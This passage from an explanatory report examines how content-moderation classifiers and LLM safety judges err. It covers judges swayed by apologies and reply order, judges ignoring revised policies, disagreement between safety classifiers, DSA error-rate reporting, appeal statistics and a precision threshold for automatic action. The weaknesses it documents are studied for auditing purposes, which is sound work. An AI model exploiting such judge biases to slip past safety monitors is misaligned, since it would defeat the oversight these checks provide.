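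Superficial features also swayed the models. The researchers paired each reply with a copy that differed only in beginning with an apology. The two were equally safe, yet GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the apologetic copy. In a more realistic comparison of replies from different chatbots, adding apologies to one chatbot's replies shifted its share of wins by up to 15 percentage points, and changing which reply came first shifted it by up to 29.

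A panel of three models with opposing biases was less easily swayed, but apologies and presentation order still affected it. Auditors can cancel much of the order effect by showing each pair in both orders. Apologies are harder to remove because they may be part of a real refusal.

*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 LLM judges, including newer models such as GPT-5.2, and found that most did not follow the policy they were given. One revised policy made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. A stricter one made even neutral information about a sensitive subject unsafe, such as a question about where to find resources on self-harm. On prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow the new policies, but changed only about 5%. With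 no policy, the judges scored about as well as with the original one.

An auditor who used such a judge to check a platform's compliance with its own rules might only be measuring how closely those rules match the judge's training. The judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often when the researchers asked them to sort the same prompts into "1" and "2" without mentioning safety. This suggests that they could understand the new rules but had trouble setting aside what they had learned about safety.

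The judges were better at using new facts. When Alloula and colleagues gave them explanations of slang and events too recent to be in most of the models' training data, average F1 on a set of English prompts rose by 0.06. Similar explanations did not consistently help on the prompts in other languages, probably because the models could already interpret most of the terms.

Different judges can also give an auditor very different results. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had three safety classifiers label answers from five models to 346 harmful questions. The table shows the percentage that each classifier called unsafe:

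| Subject of question | LlamaGuard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 4.0 | 17.0 | 21.0 |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0 | 4.2 | 22.2 |
| Fraud and scams | 14.8 | 0.2 | 16.2 |
| Suicide | 11.8 | 22.5 | 18.0 |
| All subjects | 14.1 | 16.9 | 19.6 |

An auditor using LlamaGuard would report about a fifth as many unsafe answers about biological weapons as one using WildGuard, although that comparison rests on only five questions. Some of the differences between classifiers come from the rules they apply. ShieldGemma, for example, has four policies, which cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, and none is specifically about fraud.

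Kappa between pairs of classifiers ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. The four-way kappa was 0.56, but the fourth set of labels recorded the accuracy of answers rather than their safety.

These results are a reason to check automated judges against people, not to avoid them. Suppose a judge reads 10,000 posts and flags 500. Human reviewers check 200 of the flagged posts and find that 60% are violations, which suggests that about 300 of the 500 are. They also check 300 unflagged posts and find no violations, so the judge may have missed up to 1% of the other 9,500, or 95. The auditor can then report roughly 300 to 400 violations after 500 human reviews instead of 10,000. The estimate depends on the human verdicts, so in contested categories the auditor would need a range for those as well.

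### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish some of these figures. Under the legal text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, they must report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. This duty covers online intermediaries in general, including social networks and other hosts of user content, but most micro and small firms are exempt.

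Once the European Commission designates a platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, it must report every six months instead of once a year and break down its accuracy figures by official EU language. Independent auditors must also assess its compliance with the whole Act at least once a year, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*.

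Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) counts 28 services in this group. The Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox on 31 August 2026, classifying ChatGPT as a search engine, and all three have until January 2027 to comply.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) warned that the term "accuracy" in the EU's Digital Services Act was too vague. If 1% of posts break the rules, a system that never flags anything is 99% accurate. They also pointed out that the Act didn't specify which posts to test systems on or who should decide the correct answers.

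*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) dealt with the first problem by also requiring companies to report precision and recall. Recall is the share of violations that a system catches, so it also shows the share it misses. Companies must report these figures separately for each type of moderation system and explain their method. Where possible, they should also describe how accuracy varies between groups. But each company chooses its own test sample and decides what counts as a correct answer.

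The first reports in this format covered July to December 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the overall figures from eight platforms:

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
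| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook reported perfect accuracy while missing nearly half of violations. Based on its recall, YouTube's automated systems caught about one violation in 670. If YouTube's three figures describe the same set of items, only about 1.1% of those items were violations, so a system that flagged nothing would also have scored 98.9% for accuracy.

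A company's measured recall depends on which posts it tests, so these figures don't show that X moderates far better than YouTube. A company that tests its classifier mostly on posts it has already flagged will find few misses, while one that searches all its traffic may find many. YouTube's recall is so low that it may also have defined the measure differently from the others.

Facebook and Instagram gave breakdowns for all 24 official languages, and X gave them for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

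Outsiders can check some of what companies report against a public database, to which platforms must submit a record of each moderation decision. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against user content that broke its terms, while the database held about 170,000. Facebook reported extensive automation but did not mark any decision in the database as fully automated. Such comparisons can expose inconsistent reporting, but the database doesn't include the posts, so outsiders can't use it to check whether the decisions were right.

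The yearly audits could go further. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) discusses them alongside the database as a way to verify what platforms report. The Act bars auditors with conflicts of interest, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets rules for how they work. According to X's *2025 BDO Audit Implementation Report* (2025), the accounting firm BDO examined X's compliance with all applicable and auditable duties under the Act between August 2024 and June 2025. An audit that broad may devote little time to measuring any one classifier's errors.

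Anthropic is not among the companies that must undergo audits. It calculated that its EU services had "well below" 45 million monthly users in the six months to October 2025. It must still publish a yearly report, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) introduces the first, which covers May to December 2025. This overview describes classifiers built from Claude models, hash matching for known abuse images, action against accounts, and work with its search provider to block illegal web addresses. It contains no error rates because the company's data are in separate templates.

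The report covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall within the Act. Anthropic's overview does not list those parts, so a reader can't tell from it whether they include the company's safeguards against help with weapons.

### What companies withhold

Many companies publish how much content they remove but not how often they remove it by mistake. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, gives an example from Meta, whose actions against nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled to 66.6 million in one quarter of late 2024. The total alone can't show whether users posted more of this content, Meta caught more of it, or Meta took down more posts that broke no rule.

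In 2019, experts commissioned by Facebook urged it to publish precision and recall for both human and automated decisions. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such figures, although Davy notes that it already used them internally. Ambiguous cases do make the figures less certain, which is a reason to publish them as ranges rather than withhold them. The EU's templates now require these figures for automated removals, but not the accuracy of human reviewers.

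Other gaps have more practical explanations. Snapchat reported by country because it doesn't generally track the language of its content, and Anthropic says the EU's templates don't always suit a service like Claude.ai. The text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* also allows companies to remove confidential information from the published version of an audit. This can keep useful details from attackers, but it could also hide the test results readers need to judge the auditor's conclusion.

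Researchers may eventually obtain some of the missing figures themselves. The Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest services, and Davy suggests they could use this right to examine the error rates companies calculate internally.

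## Appeals and the limits of automated enforcement

People whose posts or accounts were wrongly removed have to appeal to get them restored, because an audit can only estimate how often a safeguard errs. What an appeal can correct depends on which kind of question the safeguard got wrong.

If software wrongly matches a photograph to a listed image, a moderator can correct the mistake by comparing the two pictures, without the user having to prove anything.

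Reviewing the content again on appeal won't help if the original decision depended on a fact outside it. The user has to supply evidence, such as a licence for a song, and the company has to check it. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports complaints that Anthropic blocked accounts after their owners verified their identity with Russian documents. A passport shows its holder's nationality but not where they live. If Anthropic banned these users because it thought they were in a country it doesn't serve, those who live elsewhere could correct the mistake with proof of address. Users can't prove every relevant fact, however. A virologist can prove where she works, but not that a blocked answer could never have helped anyone build a weapon, which is one reason developers offer trusted access.

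When a verdict is contested, there may be no mistake for an appeal to correct. Suppose 60% of a platform's trained reviewers would remove an insult and 40% would leave it up. If one reviewer removes it and its author appeals to another chosen at random, the post has a 40% chance of being restored, even though neither reviewer overlooked anything. The second verdict is no better than the first unless the second reviewer explains which reading of the rule they chose and why. If they do, other reviewers can follow that reading, and people who disagree can argue against it.

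Meta's Oversight Board is an outside body that publishes reasoned rulings on a small number of cases. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations by the end of 2025 and committed to implementing 80% of them or exploring whether it could.

An appeal also needs someone who knows about the error and wants it corrected. A social media user can object when a platform leaves a threat online. But when a chatbot helps somebody plan an attack, that person has no reason to complain and the intended victim doesn't know about the conversation.

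### What Anthropic's ban figures show

Anthropic (2026) banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. In the next six months, Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million. The overturn rate, the share of appeals in which the company reversed its decision, more than tripled:

| | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
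| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Very few of the users banned in early 2026 appealed, so the 10.6% success rate for appeals doesn't show what share of all bans were wrong. If Anthropic was wrong equally often about users who didn't appeal, it made about 1.2 million wrong bans. If everyone it wrongly banned appealed and won, it made only 42,000, or 0.4% of all bans. The published figures can't show which estimate is closer, and Anthropic's reviewers may also have decided some appeals wrongly.

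The bans also cover much more than harmful requests. Anthropic's listed reasons for a ban include repeated violations of its usage policy, accounts created from unsupported locations and breaches of its terms of service. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports Anthropic's allegation that three Chinese developers used thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities. People who run such accounts have little reason to appeal, and banning them correctly is not evidence that a classifier recognises requests for help with weapons.

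Anthropic doesn't break down its figures by reason, so a change in the mix of reasons could explain the whole rise in the overturn rate. For example, if 20% of appeals about location and 2% of all other appeals succeeded throughout, and location's share of appeals grew from 7% to 48%, the overall rate would rise from 3.3% to 10.6% without Anthropic becoming less accurate at either kind of decision. The reports for the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025 mention only violations of the usage policy, while later ones add the other two reasons, so the four rows of the table may not count the same things.

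### The right to complain in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms two ways to challenge a decision. The first is a complaint to the platform, which is free and available for at least six months after the decision. Users can complain about removals, suspensions, and decisions to leave up a post they reported. The platform must give reasons for its answer, and it must reach that answer under the supervision of qualified staff, not by automated means alone. The original decision can still be fully automated, so the Act guarantees a person's involvement only to users who complain.

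That involvement may be brief. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) reports a median time of 0.9 hours to decide a complaint on Facebook or Instagram. Someone could look at a post again in that time, but could hardly check a licence or find out whether two people are friends.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports 165 million appeals to platforms over two years, of which 30% succeeded. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which adds up the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025, shows that YouTube reversed 9.6% of the decisions users challenged, TikTok 46.2% and the online shop SHEIN 93.5%. These companies differ in what they remove and in what they count as a complaint, so the figures don't rank them by accuracy.

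A user can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The platform must engage with the body in good faith, but the body can't force it to comply. Maynard found that these bodies decided 85.5% of 7,770 disputes against the platforms. Maynard could not tell whether the users had unusually strong cases or the platforms had been too generous in reviewing their own decisions.

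Missing evidence probably explains much of that figure. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, made more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 72% of them, the platform did not supply the content within 30 days, so the centre found for the user by default. Including these defaults, it decided 88% of disputes against the platforms, but when it could review the content, it disagreed with them 59% of the time. The problem was worst for suspended accounts, where the centre received enough material to review fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes.

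Winning an appeal may not change much either. Three civil society groups obtained more than 1,000 decisions from the centre on content that platforms had left up, but the centre knows of only a handful that the platforms have implemented.

People banned by an AI company may not have even this option. Appeals Centre Europe covers six social media services and no chatbots, and only some features of Claude.ai fall within the Act.

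### Overturn rates by category

Unlike Anthropic, Meta reports complaints by category. The table shows how often Meta restored content in the EU after the author complained, from January to June 2025. The Instagram figures come from a companion report by Meta (2025). The rates are approximate because some restorations followed complaints made in earlier periods.

| | Facebook removals that were automated | Restored after complaint, Facebook | Restored after complaint, Instagram |
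|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 55% | 59% |
| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 77% | 46% | 46% |
| Intellectual property | 60% | 21% | 78% |
| Fraud and deception | 54% | 54% | 37% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12% | 16% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 17% | 21% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16% | 19% |

Meta reversed its decisions on harassment and hate speech less often than those on nudity or child exploitation, even though harassment and hate speech are among the most contested categories. One likely reason is that people made most of the original decisions about bullying, and a second person following the same guidelines will usually reach the same result. By contrast, when software has removed a harmless photograph as nudity, a person can often see the mistake at once.

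That can't be the whole explanation, because software made about half the removals for hateful conduct. But consistent reviewers will also repeat any verdict the policy dictates, including those outsiders would dispute. Appeals Centre Europe, which judges with reference to human rights whether platforms have followed their own policies, disagreed with 45% of the 77 hate speech removals and 43% of the 40 harassment removals it reviewed. With so few disputes, it is hard to tell whether its staff interpret the rules differently from Meta's staff or users bring it only their best cases.

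None of these figures directly compares matching with judgment. Meta's child exploitation row combines copies of known abuse images, new images that a classifier or reviewer found, and child nudity that may not be abusive. The Appeals Centre doesn't accept disputes about child abuse material or copyright, the two areas that rely most on matching. YouTube uploaders win about two-thirds of Content ID disputes, but many of those disputes are about permission or ownership, which matching can't check. The best evidence that matching is accurate therefore comes from testing the software.

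Meta uses the share of automated actions that it later reverses, 4.1% across Facebook and Instagram, as a rough indicator of accuracy, though it warns that some restored posts weren't removed by mistake and some mistakes are never reversed. The rate varies widely by language. For Spanish posts it was 20.6% on Facebook but 6.1% on Instagram, so language alone can't explain the higher rate.

Appeals can also reveal harmful posts that platforms left up. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with platforms in 70% of the 1,433 cases in which they had kept content reported as hate speech, compared with 37% of 79 harassment cases and 31% of 310 misinformation cases. Civil society groups that specialise in hate speech sent in many of these posts, so the 70% doesn't describe ordinary reports. Still, a contested category can include many posts that a platform could remove without much doubt. After a football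 match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, a non-profit submitted hundreds of racist Instagram comments, many of which compared Black players to monkeys. Meta's policy forbids such comparisons, and the centre ruled against Meta in all 20 cases it had reviewed.

### What happened when Meta scanned for less

In January 2025, Meta decided to use automatic scanning mainly for illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. For less severe violations, it would generally wait for someone to report a post before acting. It loosened its rules on hateful conduct at the same time, which makes the effect of the scanning change harder to isolate.

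Meta soon reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook acted against 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter, the fewest since 2018. SMEX, a digital rights group, objected that mistakes had fallen partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations. The objection is sound when applied to the number of mistakes. If a platform cuts its removals from 1,000 to 500 and still gets one in ten wrong, its mistakes fall from 100 to 50, but it also removes 450 fewer violations.

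Meta measures the accuracy of its removals by precision, the share that were correct. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first global figures, above 90% for Facebook and above 87% for Instagram. By mid-2026 they were about 91% and 92%, according to the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Instagram seems to have improved since 2025, but Meta published no comparable global measurement from before it reduced scanning, so these figures can't show whether scanning less made removals more accurate.

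The change also left more harmful material online, at least for a time. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes an increase in violent and graphic content on Facebook to the company's efforts to reduce mistakes. Later changes are harder to interpret. Such content fell from about 0.20% of views to 0.16% in late 2025, after Meta adjusted its detection technology, then rose to about 0.21% by the second quarter of 2026, which Meta attributes to real-world events. Bullying on Facebook appeared to increase in the third quarter of 2025, but Meta says this was largely because it had changed how it trained the reviewers who label the samples. In a contested category, training reviewers differently can change the measured amount of harm even if users post the same things.

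Scanning less doesn't protect users from faults in the remaining systems. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled false positives.

### A rule for automatic action

Meta kept automatic scanning for the most severe violations. The rule for police referrals can also show when a company should let software act alone. Here p is the classifier's precision, C the cost of acting wrongly against a harmless item, and H the harm prevented by acting against a harmful one. The software should act when

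p > C / (C + H)

The required precision depends heavily on the action. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 10 million exchanges, the classifier flagged 5,095 exchanges, of which 95 were harmful, a precision of about 1.9%. Suppose each harmful exchange would do 10,000 units of harm, and compare two responses:

| | Fallback to a weaker model | Ban or police report |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one wrongful action (C) | 1 | 10,000 |
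| Harm prevented by one correct action (H) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Precision required | about 0.01% | 50% |
| Total harm prevented | 950,000 | 950,000 |
| Total cost to harmless users | 5,000 | 50 million |
| Act automatically? | Yes | No |

The same classifier is easily good enough for the fallback and far too imprecise for the ban.

An operator should apply the rule separately to groups of items with similar scores, because high overall precision can hide a group with low precision. Suppose software flags 1,000 posts. Of the 800 with the highest scores, 97% are violations, but only 40% of the other 200 are. Overall precision is about 86%, which passes a 50% test. The lower-scoring group fails it, so the operator should not remove those posts automatically.

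The rule also compares acting only with doing nothing, while a company can often ask a person first. If a review costs R and the reviewer is always right, acting without a review is better only when the expected cost of mistakes is lower than the cost of the review:

(1 − p) × C < R, or p > 1 − R/C

If preventing one wrongful ban is worth 100 reviews, software should ban people without review only when its precision exceeds 99%. At 60% precision, banning the user is still better than ignoring the flag, but reviewing the case first is better than either. A fallback inconveniences the user so little that reviewing each one first would seldom be worthwhile. In an emergency, a company may have to act at a lower precision because the harm could happen while the case waits for a reviewer.

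A good appeals process lowers C, the harm done by a wrongful ban, but only for people who use it. Suppose a wrongful ban does 100 units of harm and a correct one prevents 100, which makes the required precision 50%. If every wrongly banned user appealed and got the account back quickly, C might fall to 10 and the required precision to about 9%. But if only one in 20 did so, C would average 95.5 and the required precision would still be about 49%. A company therefore can't justify careless automatic bans by pointing to an appeal form that few people use.

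### When two fair panels disagree

The rule requires a value for p, and in a contested category there may be more than one defensible value. Suppose a platform asks two careful panels, both familiar with the written policy, to check the same 1,000 posts that its software flagged as harassment. The first panel reads the policy broadly and finds 900 violations, while the second reads it narrowly and finds 500. Precision is therefore 90% by the first panel's count and 50% by the second's.

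The platform has decided that wrongly removing a post is twice as bad as leaving up a post that breaks the rule, so C is 2, H is 1 and the required precision is 67%. Whoever chooses the panel that labels the posts then determines whether the platform should remove them automatically. By the first panel's labels, automatic removal prevents 900 units of harm and causes 200, so the platform should go ahead. By the second panel's labels, it prevents 500 and causes 1,000, so the platform should not.

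Averaging the two figures gives 70%, just enough to allow automatic removal, but giving both panels equal weight needs its own justification. The panels may also disagree about C and H, since people who read a harassment rule broadly are likely to think insults do more damage.

A platform that publishes only one figure can easily overlook this problem. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that when the company measures its accuracy, two people may label the same post, and a third breaks any tie. Meta presents this as a safeguard against labelling mistakes, and it works well for those. But if only 60% of reviewers would call a post a violation, this procedure will count it as one about 65% of the time.

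The rule is still useful where the panels' disagreement doesn't affect the answer, as with the fallback in the table above, where either panel's figure would be far more than enough. For removals, the platform could look for kinds of post that both panels condemn, which must account for between 400 and 500 of the 1,000, and let software remove those if it can recognise them reliably. People would have to decide the rest and give reasons that the posters could challenge.
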